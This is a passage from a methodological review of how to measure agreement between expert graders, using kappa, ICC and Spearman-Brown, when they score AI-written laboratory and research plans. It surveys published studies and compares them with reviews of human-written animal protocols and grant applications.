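For scores on a longer scale, such as 0 to 100, the usual measure is the *intraclass correlation coefficient* (ICC). It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between plans. The remaining variation comes from some graders being more lenient than others and from error, which includes graders' differing reactions to particular plans. There are two definitions:

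$$\text{ICC}_{\text{agreement}} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{plans}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{plans}}+\sigma^2_{\text{graders}}+\sigma^2_{\text{error}}} \qquad \text{ICC}_{\text{consistency}} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{plans}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{plans}}+\sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

Consistency ignores differences in leniency. For graders A and B, who are always one point apart, consistency is 1, while absolute agreement is about 0.72. Consistency is enough for comparing AI systems if the same graders score all of them, because a lenient grader raises every system's score equally. A decision based on a pass mark needs absolute agreement. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) suggests calculating both, because consistency well above absolute agreement shows that some graders are systematically more lenient than others.

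In practice, researchers estimate the ICC with an analysis of variance. For $k$ graders who all score the same $n$ plans, absolute agreement for one grader is

$$\frac{MS_P - MS_E}{MS_P + (k-1)MS_E + \frac{k}{n}(MS_G - MS_E)}$$

where $MS_P$, $MS_G$ and $MS_E$ are the mean squares for plans, graders and error. Leaving out the last term in the denominator gives consistency. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, count ten forms of the ICC and ask researchers to name the one they used. If a single reviewer will make the decisions, the right form is usually absolute agreement for one grader in a two-way random-effects model, which treats the graders as a sample from a larger pool of similar experts.

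The ICC can be close to zero even when graders' scores are close together. Suppose graders are equally lenient and their errors have a standard deviation of half a point. If the plans' true quality has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the ICC is 2.25/(2.25 + 0.25), or 0.90. If that standard deviation is half a point, the ICC is 0.50, and if it is a tenth of a point, the ICC is 0.04. The graders are equally precise in all three cases, but the ICC falls because the plans differ less in quality.

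The estimate can be negative when there are few plans. In each of the sets below, two graders differ by one point on four plans and agree on the fifth.

| Set of five plans | Grader A | Grader B | Average difference | ICC (consistency) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 2, 2, 6, 6, 9 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| Similar | 7, 8, 7, 8, 7 | 8, 7, 8, 7, 7 | 0.8 | −0.67 |

The ICC estimates a share of variation, which can't be negative, so when an estimate comes out below zero, researchers usually treat it as zero. A study of biomarker plans in the next section reported a negative estimate. The average difference in points between graders helps show whether a low ICC comes from careless grading or from similar plans. Even when similar plans are the cause, a low ICC is good reason to be cautious about using the scores to choose among them.

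Rare faults lower kappa for much the same reason. Kappa for pass-or-fail verdicts is close to the ICC calculated with a pass scored as 1 and a fail as 0, and when nearly every plan is sound, the plans are similar to one another.

### From one grader to an average

Averaging several graders' scores keeps the differences between plans and reduces the error. If one grader's score has a reliability of $\rho_1$, the *Spearman–Brown formula* gives the reliability of an average over $k$ graders:

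$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho_1}{1+(k-1)\rho_1}$$

If a single grader's reliability is 0.40, the average of three graders has a reliability of 1.2/1.8, or 0.67, and the average of five has 0.77. Reaching 0.90 would take 14 graders.

The formula also works in reverse, which is useful when a study reports only the figure for an average:

$$\rho_1 = \frac{\rho_k}{k-(k-1)\rho_k}$$

If the average of four graders' scores has a reliability of 0.80, a single grader's score has a reliability of only 0.50 (0.8/1.6). A laboratory that relies on one grader should use the single-grader figure.

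The ICC for a single rater can be much lower than the ICC for the average of all raters. In *Measuring how motivation affects information quality assessment*, a group of 265 people rated the accuracy of six items. The ICC was 0.31 for one rater and 0.99 for the average of all 265. The study sensibly used the single-rater figure as its measure of agreement.

The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that the graders are interchangeable and that their errors are independent. If every grader adds ampicillin out of habit and overlooks the same fault, averaging more graders' scores won't remove the mistake, even if reliability becomes very high.

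### Matching the measure to the design

| What graders give | Design | Suitable measure |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | The same two reviewers judge every plan | Cohen's kappa, plus agreement on failures |
| Pass or fail, or other unordered categories | Three or more graders per plan | Fleiss' kappa, or Conger's version if the same people judge every plan |
| A short ordered scale, such as 1–5 | The same two graders score every plan | Weighted kappa |
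| A short ordered scale | Three or more graders | Krippendorff's alpha with an ordinal distance |
| Any of these | Some scores are missing | Krippendorff's alpha with a distance that suits the scale |
| Rankings | Two or more graders rank the same plans | Kendall's W |
| A long scale, such as 0–100 | One reviewer will decide alone | ICC for one grader, absolute agreement |
| A long scale | A panel's average will decide | ICC for an average, absolute agreement |
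| A long scale | The same graders compare AI systems | ICC for consistency |

A study that reports a coefficient for categorical scores should also report percent agreement. The full table of counts is even better, because readers can use it to calculate any of the agreement measures themselves.

Researchers often choose a coefficient that doesn't fit their design. Caban judged that 11 of the 55 papers in his survey did so. Five of these used an unweighted kappa-type coefficient on an ordered scale. Another four applied a measure of agreement between raters to repeated runs of one AI model, where there was no second rater. His count is somewhat debatable, since the survey's raters agreed only modestly about which coefficients fit.

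### Verbal labels

Papers often describe a coefficient with a word such as "substantial". The best-known labels come from Landis and Koch's 1977 article on kappa. Other measures have their own conventions.

| Source | Measure | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Landis and Koch | Kappa | 0–0.20 slight, 0.21–0.40 fair, 0.41–0.60 moderate, 0.61–0.80 substantial, 0.81–1 almost perfect |
| Krippendorff | Alpha | At least 0.80 for reliable conclusions, at least 0.667 for tentative ones |
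| Koo and Li | ICC | Below 0.5 poor, 0.5–0.75 moderate, 0.75–0.9 good, above 0.9 excellent |

A value of 0.65 is "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale, "moderate" on Koo and Li's, and too low even for tentative conclusions on Krippendorff's. Kowalska and colleagues call these scales' cut-offs somewhat arbitrary, and Caban argues that Landis and Koch's cut-offs have no special authority in AI evaluation. He proposes minimum values of alpha that rise with the stakes, from 0.67 for exploratory work to 0.80 for scores that decide whether a system is deployed. This is more sensible than using one scale for every purpose, although the exact numbers are a matter of judgment.

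Vanbelle and her coauthors also advise against the labels, partly because people apply them to measures they weren't made for. In *Rater Dependence in Emergency Department Catheter-Appropriateness Audits*, two raters made 1,170 decisions about whether patients met the criteria for a catheter. Kappa was 0.63, or "substantial", but AC1 for the same decisions was 0.89, or "almost perfect". The labels differ even more for the 100 plans, where agreement is "fair" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1, so a researcher could choose the coefficient that gives the more favorable label.

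It makes more sense to set a minimum level of agreement before grading starts, for a specific measure and decision. For a safety check, the minimum might apply to how well graders agree on failures, measured on a set of plans with a realistic share of faults.

### Small samples

Labels also ignore uncertainty. When two reviewers fail the same share of plans, $\pi$, the standard error of kappa over $n$ plans is approximately

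$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1-\kappa}{n}\left[(1-\kappa)(1-2\kappa)+\frac{\kappa(2-\kappa)}{2\pi(1-\pi)}\right]}$$

The standard error for the 100 plans is 0.15, which gives a 95% interval of −0.03 to 0.57, so the reviewers' agreement could be anywhere from no better than chance to "moderate". The interval for the balanced set is narrower, 0.63 to 0.89, because neither verdict is rare.

Agreement on failures is just as uncertain, with an interval from roughly 13% to 62%, because it depends only on the 15 plans that at least one reviewer failed. Scoring another 100 ordinary plans would add only about 15 more of these. Adding faulty plans to the test set would be quicker, but the resulting figure would apply to that set and not to the laboratory's usual plans.

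Smaller studies can be almost uninformative. In the example with 20 heart-rate recordings, two of the obstetricians agree on 85% and have a kappa of 0.69, with an interval of 0.38 to 1.00. Vanbelle and her coauthors calculate that, if 35% of recordings were abnormal, estimating agreement of around 80% to within five percentage points would take 144 recordings with three observers or 95 with eight.

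Standard formulas for confidence intervals work poorly with two graders and fewer than 30 plans, or when agreement is above about 0.9. For the dogs' right eyes, where the specialists agreed on 57 of 58, a standard formula gave kappa an upper limit of 1.17, although kappa can't exceed 1. Some software uses a standard error that is valid only for testing whether kappa is zero, which tends to make the interval too narrow.

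A *bootstrap* is often safer. The researcher draws plans at random, with replacement, from the original set to make a new set of the same size, keeping all the scores for each plan together. The researcher repeats this a few thousand times, recalculates the coefficient for each new set, and uses the middle 95% of the results as the interval. In the breast cancer study, the bootstrap widened the interval for one measure of estrogen receptors from 0.76–0.99 to 0.65–1.00. Neither interval accounts for how the result might change with a different set of readers.

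## Reported agreement on correctness, completeness and feasibility

Few studies report how well experts agree on AI-written plans, and those that do are small, with two to eight graders and 18 to 60 items. Their results vary a lot by criterion. Three experts agreed closely on whether individual steps of a computational protocol were correct. Agreement on feasibility ranged from fairly good among three students at one institution to none among eight graders from three institutions. No study described here measured expert agreement on whether a laboratory protocol is complete.

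Some of these studies report only the reliability of a panel's average score. For those studies, the single-grader figures below come from the Spearman–Brown formula.

### Correctness

Luo and colleagues report the highest agreement, a Fleiss' kappa of 0.85. Their system, BioResearcher, plans computational analyses of biomedical data. It wrote 18 protocols for a single research objective, and three experts independently marked each step as correct or incorrect.

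The average correctness score was also 0.85, by coincidence. BioResearcher's steps are usually too long to incur the penalty for brevity, so the experts must have accepted roughly 85% of the steps. That is enough to work out how often they agreed:

$$p_e = 0.85^2 + 0.15^2 = 0.745 \qquad p_o = 0.745 + 0.85 \times (1 - 0.745) \approx 0.96$$

Any two experts agreed on about 96% of the steps. When one expert marked a step as wrong, another also did about 87% of the time, which is the more important figure for a safety check.

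These figures are still for individual steps. BioResearcher's protocols averaged 34 steps in the study's main comparison. If the 18 protocols were as long, and disagreements were spread randomly across steps, two experts would agree on every step in only about 27% of protocols ($0.962^{34}$). Disagreements probably cluster in some protocols, which would make the true share higher, but Luo and colleagues did not ask the experts to judge whole protocols.

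The experts also had an easier job than most reviewers. All 18 protocols had the same objective, which Luo and colleagues chose partly so that the experts could get to know the subject well. Experts can also check many computational steps by looking up facts, such as whether a named dataset contains tumor samples. They can't look up whether a particular technician's cells will survive a wash.

BioResearcher also turns its protocols into code, and on average 63% of the resulting tasks ran successfully. Comparing the failed tasks with the experts' verdicts on the corresponding steps would have given some evidence of whether the experts were accurate, as well as whether they agreed. That evidence would have been weak because about two thirds of the failures had minor causes such as a wrong file path.

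Agreement was much lower in materials science. *Towards Fully-Automated Materials Discovery* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) presents AlchemyBench, which tests how well language models write recipes for making materials. A senior scientist picked ten published syntheses, and two OpenAI models each wrote one recipe per synthesis. Eight graders from three institutions scored the 20 recipes from 1 to 5 on seven criteria, averaging 23 minutes per recipe.

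The paper calls the graders experts, but its appendix describes them as master's students and PhD candidates. The graders also rated their own confidence, which averaged 4.47 in the most confident group (three master's students at one institution) and 1.90 in the least confident. Kim and colleagues report the ICC for the average score of all eight graders and for that of the three most confident.

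| Criterion | Average of eight | One of the eight | Average of three | One of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable materials | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| Suitable equipment | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| "Completeness" of the procedure | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| Similarity to the published procedure | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Feasibility of the procedure | −0.58 | −0.05 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
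| Suitable tests of the product | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| Similarity of predicted to actual properties | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Overall score | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The form of ICC that they used, ICC(3,k), normally measures consistency, so absolute agreement may have been lower still.

The criteria closest to correctness are whether the materials and equipment suit the synthesis. Kim and colleagues conclude that the larger panel reached a better consensus on materials, because its averaged scores had a reliability of 0.80, compared with 0.61 for the smaller panel. But single graders were almost equally reliable in the two panels, at 0.33 and 0.34. The larger panel's average is more reliable only because averaging eight scores removes more error than averaging three. For equipment, the averaged scores were equally reliable in both panels, although single graders in the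 smaller panel were about twice as reliable.

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement between individual graders, so Luo and colleagues' 0.85 should be compared with the 0.33 for materials, not the 0.80. The remaining gap probably has a lot to do with the fact that Luo and colleagues' graders judged single steps, while the materials graders judged whole recipes. Approving a plan is more like judging a whole recipe.

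Kim and colleagues did ask about correctness in a separate exercise, in which eight experts checked ten recipes that GPT-4o had extracted from published papers. The ICC was 0.258 for the eight experts' average score, or about 0.04 for a single grader. But the mean score was 4.7 out of 5, so the recipes hardly differed in quality, and a low ICC was likely however carefully the experts graded. The result is not much use for predicting agreement on plans of mixed quality.

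### Completeness

Luo and colleagues left completeness out of the direct scoring because they considered it too open to interpretation. The experts did score level of detail (whether each step gives enough information), which covers part of completeness. They also scored structure (how well organized the protocol is). Agreement, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.68 for detail and 0.61 for structure.

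The paper describes these results as strong consensus, which seems generous because three random rankings would give a W of 0.33 on average. The average correlation between two experts' rankings was about 0.52 for detail and 0.42 for structure. All the results were statistically significant, but this is evidence only that the experts agreed more than they would by chance.

The paper also reports a kappa of 0.66 for completeness, which is easy to misread because it measures agreement about GPT-4o's assessments of the 18 protocols. Three experts judged whether GPT-4o's verdicts and reasons were right. For completeness, GPT-4o had listed steps that should be added, so the experts were agreeing about a ready-made list of omissions, which is easier than noticing them unaided.

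The experts' agreement in this exercise, measured by kappa, was higher for every other criterion than for completeness: 0.88 for the order of steps, 0.90 for structure, 0.92 for detail and 0.95 for correctness. These figures don't really show that completeness is the hardest criterion to agree on, because kappa is lower when rejections are rarer. The experts upheld 91% of GPT-4o's verdicts on completeness, compared with 75% of its verdicts on order. The published figures imply that two experts agreed on roughly 95% of the verdicts for both of these criteria.

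AlchemyBench defines procedure completeness as whether the procedure is "well-organized and logically structured". A well-organized recipe could still leave out the drying step, so the ICC of 0.23 for this criterion is evidence about agreement on organization rather than on completeness.

In the exercise with recipes extracted from papers, completeness meant that nothing was missing. The ICC was 0.695 for the average of eight graders, or 0.22 for a single grader. Those graders could compare each recipe with the paper it came from. Someone reviewing a plan for a new experiment has no such paper, so I expect agreement to be lower, although no result here tests that.

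### Feasibility

AlchemyBench asks whether a procedure could "be realistically executed in a lab". On this criterion the eight graders' ICC was −0.58, the lowest figure in the study. For an average of several graders, the ICC for consistency is

$$1 - \frac{MS_E}{MS_P}$$

so here the mean square for error was 1.58 times the mean square for recipes. Scores given at random would produce a ratio of about 1. In other words, the eight graders' scores give no sign that they saw some recipes as more feasible than others.

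The three most confident students had an ICC of 0.70 for feasibility, or 0.44 for a single grader. With only 20 recipes, the 95% interval for the single-grader figure is roughly 0.16 to 0.69. Kim and colleagues conclude that small, confident groups judge feasibility more consistently. They may be right, but these three students also shared an institution, and probably much of their equipment and training. With only one such group, there is no way to tell whether confidence or a common workplace made the difference. On another criterion, how to test the product, the three agreed less than the full panel did.

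*Evaluating LLMs' Divergent Thinking Capabilities for Scientific Idea Generation with Minimal Context* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) provides some indirect evidence. Six experts rated 22 ideas about partial differential equations, which describe things like heat and fluid flow. Eleven language models had written two ideas each, with a limit of 100 words. The experts rated originality, feasibility and clarity from 1 to 10 without knowing which model had written each idea.

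For the average of the six experts, the ICC was 0.823 for originality, 0.782 for clarity and 0.453 for feasibility. For one expert, the feasibility figure becomes

$$\rho_1 = \frac{0.453}{6 - 5 \times 0.453} \approx 0.12$$

A single expert's score has a reliability of 0.12, so its typical error is about 94% as large as the spread of all the scores. Reaching a reliability of 0.7 would require averaging the scores of 17 such experts. Single-expert scores were considerably more reliable for originality (0.44) and clarity (0.37).

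The experts may have found feasibility harder to judge, and Ruan and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the difficulty of judging it from a brief description. Or the ideas may have differed less in feasibility than in originality. Many of the ideas involve using machine learning to solve equations faster, and two from the same model are nearly word-for-word copies.

An idea of this kind also lacks the reagents, instruments and sequence of steps found in a laboratory protocol, and "feasible" means roughly that the mathematics could work. Graders might well agree more on a full protocol because it gives them more detail to judge, although the eight graders in AlchemyBench didn't agree on recipes that specified materials, equipment and procedures.

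### Overall quality

Some studies use a single score for the whole plan. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), six language models planned how to use public data on gene activity to predict which lung cancer patients would respond to immunotherapy. The plans had to explain how to choose datasets, analyze them statistically and validate the result. Each model did the task both with and without a package of reusable instructions and analysis tools. Two blinded experts independently rated all 21 outputs on a seven-point scale.

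The experts' overall scores differed by only 0.67 points on average, but the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) for a single rating was −0.15. For methodological quality, the average difference was 0.54 points and the ICC was 0.02.

An average gap of 0.67 points is small, but it doesn't show that the graders agreed on which outputs were better. It could come from identical scores on seven outputs and a one-point difference on the other 14. Two graders who tossed a coin to give each output a 5 or a 6, without reading it, would differ by only 0.5 points on average. An ICC of about zero means that two scores for the same output are no closer than two scores for different outputs.

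The ICC may be low partly because the outputs were about equally good (average scores were 5.50 with the package and 5.11 without). It is also very imprecise because it is based on 21 outputs and two experts.

Yao and colleagues point out that the experts typically disagreed by more than the package's 0.39-point benefit, and they treat the benefit as unconfirmed. I agree with their caution, but the comparison makes their result look slightly weaker than it is, because 0.39 is a difference between averages over nine and 12 outputs, and averages contain less error than single scores. A better reason for caution is the 95% interval for the benefit, which runs from −0.04 to 0.90.

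Each output also received two ratings from a pool of four reviewers who knew biomedicine but didn't specialize in this area. The ICC was 0.11 for quality and 0.03 for workflow, but 0.45 for perceived risk, which covered problems such as likely errors and overstated conclusions. I wouldn't read too much into one result from a small sample, but it would be worth testing whether people agree more about what could go wrong with a plan than about how good it is.

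### Averages per system and scores for single plans

In *Beyond Accuracy*, averaging the scores for each AI model raised agreement on one criterion and lowered it on another. The AI agents had to identify which of 20 mechanisms explained a simulated chemical reaction. They could run up to five experiments, choosing the starting concentrations each time. Two chemistry researchers scored 60 records of the agents' reasoning, six from each of ten models, on a scale of 0 to 2.

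For *experiment design*, the graders scored whether the proposed experiment tested the difference between mechanisms that the agent had identified. For *predictive reasoning*, they scored whether the agent predicted how the results would differ from one mechanism to another. One agent proposed an experiment with very little starting material, because one of the possible mechanisms would stall without it and others would not. Another agent, working on the same reaction, proposed adding some of the product, which had little to do with the difference the experiment was meant to test.

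The correlations between the two researchers' scores were as follows, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| | Averaged for each model | Single records |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive reasoning | 0.94 (0.76 to 1.00) | 0.65 (0.45 to 0.81) |
| Experiment design | 0.60 (−0.26 to 0.91) | 0.73 (0.51 to 0.90) |

The 0.94 correlation is for predictions. For experiment design, averaging lowered the correlation. Averaging each model's records reduces random error, but it also removes the differences between that model's good and bad records. If the models are about equally good on average, the remaining variation is mostly error. With only ten models, the drop could also be due to chance, since the interval for the lower correlation includes zero.

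A reviewer who decides on one plan at a time needs the second column, and the difference is large in practice. Suppose two experts' scores roughly follow a bell curve, and each expert approves the half of the plans they scored higher. With a correlation of 0.94, they would reach different verdicts on about 11% of plans. With a correlation of 0.65, they would differ on about 27%. If each expert rejected only their lowest-scoring tenth, then with a correlation of 0.65 each would approve about 57% of the plans the other rejected.

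These records also differ considerably from laboratory protocols. The agents chose three concentrations for a simulated reaction, so nobody had to decide how to mix anything or predict what might go wrong in the lab.

### Studies of laboratory protocols

In several recent studies, experts assessed AI-written protocols for real laboratory work, or tasks based on such protocols. Most of the published figures do not measure how well two experts agree about a plan.

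Jiang and colleagues come closest to reporting agreement on correctness, completeness and feasibility. In their study, three laboratory scientists ranked protocols from seven systems and agreed only moderately. A ranking combines all three criteria in one judgment, so it can't show which of them the scientists disagreed about.

The same study reports a correlation of 0.929 between the scientists' combined preferences and an automated score, each summarized as one figure per system. With seven systems and no ties, a rank correlation of 0.929 means the two rankings were identical except for two swapped pairs of neighboring systems. The correlation does not measure agreement between the scientists, who could have disagreed about many individual protocols and still produced this result.

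Li and colleagues published only a comparison of averages, and the experts in *BioMARS 2.0* confirmed suggested scores instead of giving their own. The BioMARS rubric would still work well for a study of agreement. It awards up to 100 points across separately scored criteria, including whether the protocol covers the required functions, how well it is structured and whether it keeps the right parameters. If two experts applied it unaided to even a few dozen of the 376 outputs, they could calculate their agreement on each criterion.

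For BenchBench-Protocol, Sivakumar and colleagues reported the share of retained tasks that received each rating from the expert reviewers, but not how often two reviewers gave the same rating. The experts rated the questions, and a language model graded the answers. The paper also reports 81.2% exact agreement between two language models that graded the same answers.

*Biomni*, a study of a biomedical AI agent, describes a set of plans that would be well suited to measuring agreement between graders. Researchers gave ten DNA-cloning tasks to the agent, to a language model, to a trainee with a master's degree and to a postdoctoral researcher with more than five years of cloning experience, and asked each for complete protocols. Plans from such different sources are likely to vary realistically in quality, so graders who don't know the source would have real differences to find.

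A high kappa can also come from a study with only one human grader. *Can LLM design high-quality experiments?* (2026) used quadratic-weighted kappa to compare a human expert's scores for each of 60 sampled plans with a language model's. The researchers revised the rubric and the model's instructions until kappa reached their threshold of 0.75 on all six criteria. They concluded that the model is about as reliable as a second human rater. But they had no second human rater to compare it with, and a kappa tuned to pass a threshold tends to overstate agreement on new plans.

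### Comparing the results

The table below lists the main results. The last figure in each row is for single graders. The studies use different agreement coefficients, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Criterion | Study | Graders and material | Reported agreement | Between single graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness of steps | Luo and colleagues | 3 experts, 18 computational protocols | Kappa 0.85 | 0.85 |
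| Suitable materials | Kim and colleagues | 8 students, 20 materials recipes | ICC 0.80 for the average | 0.33 |
| Level of detail | Luo and colleagues | 3 experts, 18 computational protocols | Kendall's W 0.68 | 0.52 |
| Feasibility | Kim and colleagues | 8 students, 20 materials recipes | ICC −0.58 for the average | About 0 |
| Feasibility | Kim and colleagues | The 3 most confident of these students | ICC 0.70 for the average | 0.44 |
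| Feasibility | Ruan and colleagues | 6 experts, 22 short mathematical ideas | ICC 0.453 for the average | 0.12 |
| Overall quality | Yao and colleagues | 2 experts, 21 computational research plans | ICC −0.15 | About 0 |
| Experiment design | *Beyond Accuracy* | 2 chemistry researchers, 60 records of simulated experiments | Correlation 0.73 | 0.73 |

Only the materials recipes describe laboratory bench work, and students graded them. No row covers experienced biologists scoring full laboratory protocols criterion by criterion, so applying these figures to such protocols is extrapolation.

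For correctness, the evidence supports having experts who know the subject well check plans step by step. These experts should find many of the same errors. The evidence doesn't support quoting 0.85 as the agreement on whether to approve a plan.

There is no good existing figure for agreement on completeness. A team that needs one will have to measure it, after informing the graders of who will carry out the plan.

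I would treat one person's feasibility score as unreliable until a trial with the laboratory's own reviewers shows otherwise. The agreement of 0.44 among students at one institution gives some hope that people who know the same facilities can agree more closely. A laboratory could test this with little effort by having two of its scientists independently judge the same 30 or so plans.

An overall quality score looks like a poor basis for approval. In the only direct test here, graders agreed on it no more than expected by chance, although the test was small and the plans may have been too similar to tell apart.

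## Finding out why graders disagree

An agreement figure doesn't show why graders disagree or how to address it. One grader may be stricter than another, the rubric may be vague, or the graders may have different laboratories in mind. One grader may also have found a fault in the plan that the other missed, which makes the disagreement especially useful. Researchers can usually separate these causes if they kept every grader's first scores and asked for short comments.

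### A strict grader or a disputed plan

Suppose three graders score six plans for feasibility from 1 to 10.

| Plan | A | B | C | A − B | A − C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 7 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 7 | 2 | −2 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 | −2 |
| Average | 6.5 | 4.5 | 6.5 | 2 | 0 |

Graders A and B never give the same score, while A and C give the same score to half of the plans. Yet the squared difference between the two scores averages 4 for both pairs. If $d$ is the difference between two graders' scores for a plan, then

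$$\overline{d^2} = (\bar d)^2 + \text{var}(d)$$

where $(\bar d)^2$ comes from a constant difference in strictness and $\text{var}(d)$ from disagreement about particular plans. For A and B the sum is 4 + 0, and for A and C it is 0 + 4. Graders B and C disagree in both ways, so theirs is 4 + 4.

Changing a grader's pass mark corrects only for a difference in strictness. With a pass mark of 6, A approves plans 1 to 4 and B approves only plans 1 and 2. Lowering B's pass mark to 4 makes their verdicts identical. No pass mark for C would make C's verdicts match A's, because C gave the lowest score to plan 3, which A approves.

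Six plans are too few for this. B scores two points lower than C on average, but the difference varies so much from plan to plan that the 95% interval for the average gap runs from −0.3 to 4.3. With 30 plans and the same spread, the interval would run from about 1.2 to 2.8.

A laboratory can give each grader a separate pass mark, or it can have everyone score a few reference plans first and discuss what a passing plan looks like. Neither remedy shows whose standard is right. If B is strict because she has watched similar plans fail, moving her pass mark to match A's discards the better standard.

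### Signs of each cause

| Cause | Sign in the scores and comments | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A strict or lenient grader | A similar gap on nearly every plan | Shared reference plans, or a separate pass mark for each grader |
| A vague criterion | Scatter on one criterion, even for simple plans, with comments that answer different questions | A narrower question, with an example for each score |
| Different assumptions about the laboratory | Disagreement mostly about plans that need special equipment, materials or skills | A written description of the laboratory and of who will do the work |
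| Several valid designs | Comments that propose different methods without naming an error | Separate questions about whether the design is acceptable and whether the grader would choose it |
| Different expertise | Disagreement mostly about plans that use one technique, with specialists agreeing among themselves | Graders who know the technique, and a "can't judge" option |
| A fault that one grader missed | One low score for an otherwise well-rated plan, with a specific comment | Someone who checks the comment |

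Grader C's scores could have two of these causes. Suppose C comments that plan 3 uses more culture than it makes. Anyone can check that, and one correct comment of this sort matters more than any number of high scores. Averaging the scores would hide the problem, because plan 3 averages 5 across the three graders, the same as plan 5, in which nobody has found a fault.

Plans 5 and 6 might both need a pipetting robot, which C's laboratory has and A's doesn't. A and C would then score the plans differently because they assumed different equipment, even though they agreed about the plans themselves. Researchers can test this by specifying the available equipment and asking both graders to score the plans again. If the gap remains, it has another cause.

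A vague criterion produces similar scatter in scores, but it affects simple plans as much as unusual ones. A quick test is to ask each grader to write down the question they were answering. When scoring completeness, one grader might write "Could someone in my group follow this?" and another "Is every detail on the page?" Both may be answering their own question accurately, so a list of the laboratory's equipment wouldn't bring their scores closer.

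When graders prefer different valid designs, such as different glycerol concentrations, their preferences can be mistaken for errors in the plan. Luo and colleagues avoided such disputes by not asking about completeness. A reviewer can instead ask both "Would this work?" and "Would you do it differently?" The first answer goes into the verdict, and the second is advice for the person who runs the experiment.

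Two common causes of missed faults are unfamiliarity with a technique, which tends to hide faults that involve it, and reading too quickly, which can hide faults anywhere. More time helps only hurried graders. Without a "can't judge" option, a grader who has never used a technique has to guess whether a step involving it is fine, and will probably say yes because most steps are.

A useful first step, before looking for differences between graders, is to check whether each grader agrees with their own earlier scores. The University Times, a newspaper at the University of Pittsburgh, quoted a researcher who had submitted two identical applications for animal experiments and "received two completely different reviews". That is one person's complaint, and different people may have written the two reviews, but it suggests an easy test. Each grader scores a few plans twice, some weeks apart and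 under different labels. If a grader's two scores for the same plan differ as much as two graders' scores do, random inconsistency is enough to explain the disagreement.

### Disagreement about plans written by people

If AI authorship were the main cause of disagreement, experts should agree well about plans that people wrote. Reviews of animal experiments, which resemble the approval of a laboratory plan, offer a test of this. In the United States, an Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee must review the written protocol before an experiment starts.

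Plous and Herzog (2001), in *Reliability of protocol reviews for animal research*, recruited a random sample of 50 of these committees. Each committee submitted three animal behavior research protocols it had recently reviewed, and another committee in the sample then reviewed them. Across the 150 protocols, the first and second approval decisions were statistically unrelated. When one committee disapproved a protocol, the other usually approved it.

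This sounds as if the committees were tossing coins, but the result has a less dramatic explanation. According to Hansen, Goodman and Chandna (2012), in *Analysis of Animal Research Ethics Committee Membership at American Institutions*, the committees in the study approved 98% of their own protocols. If that rate held for the 150 protocols, the home committees turned down only three. Suppose the outside committees turned down half of the protocols, including all three of those. Kappa would still be only

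$$\kappa = \frac{0.52 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.04$$

The home committees rejected so few protocols that the study could hardly have found a strong relation between their decisions and those of the outsiders. The study is better evidence that the two groups differed in strictness, since the home committees also rated their own protocols much more favorably than outsiders did.

Commentators disagree about the reason for that difference. In an opinion article, *The institutional review board is an impediment to human research*, the anesthesiologist Rice (2011) concludes that committees favor researchers from their own institution. Hansen and coauthors attribute the difference to the committees' membership.

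Hansen and colleagues found that animal researchers made up 67% of the average committee at 21 leading research institutions. Their article lists the animal-rights group PETA among its affiliations, and they didn't test whether committees with fewer researchers decide differently.

A more innocent explanation is that the home committee knew more, because its members knew the facilities and could ask the researcher questions, while the outside committee had only the written protocol. Reviewers found 61% of the protocols hard to understand, badly designed or weakly justified, and by Rice's account they mostly or entirely failed to understand about 35%. Reviewers who can't follow a plan have to fill the gaps with their own assumptions, which will differ.

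Committees also follow different procedures, which could produce different verdicts even if their members judged the protocols the same way. The researchers anticipated this and planned to have about 500 individual members rate each protocol's qualities as well, according to their grant summary on Grantome, a database of research funding. Varga (2013), in *Critical Analysis of Assessment Studies of the Animal Ethics Review Process*, reports that these individual ratings differed significantly on every aspect except expected pain, so procedure can't fully explain the disagreement.

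Some of the disagreement may concern values. *Consistency of judgements on animal research protocols*, a commentary on the study, notes a common assumption that there is a right answer and that a well-run committee will usually find it. An earlier experiment suggests that this assumption holds better for some questions than for others. According to Varga, Dresser had 32 committees review four hypothetical protocols in 1989. The committees generally agreed that the protocols needed changes to reduce pain and distress, but agreed less about how to judge whether using animals was justified. *How animal ethics committees make decisions*, a later review of the research, lists a lack of guidance, members' competence and their differing values among the influences on decisions.

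Grant applications are closer to short research designs. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health. Two scores for the same application were no more alike than scores for different applications. But Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) pointed out in *When zero may not be zero* that all 25 applications had eventually won funding, so they probably differed little in quality. Using real reviews, they showed that reliability can be clearly positive across all applications and still come out at zero among the best ones.

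In *Ground, Iterate, Trace*, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed expert ratings of 98 research proposals about language models, 49 written by AI and 49 by people. Most proposals had only two ratings. Yu and colleagues randomly split each proposal's ratings into two halves, averaged each half and correlated the two sets of averages, repeating this 2,000 times. The mean correlation was 0.262 for novelty and 0.123 for feasibility.

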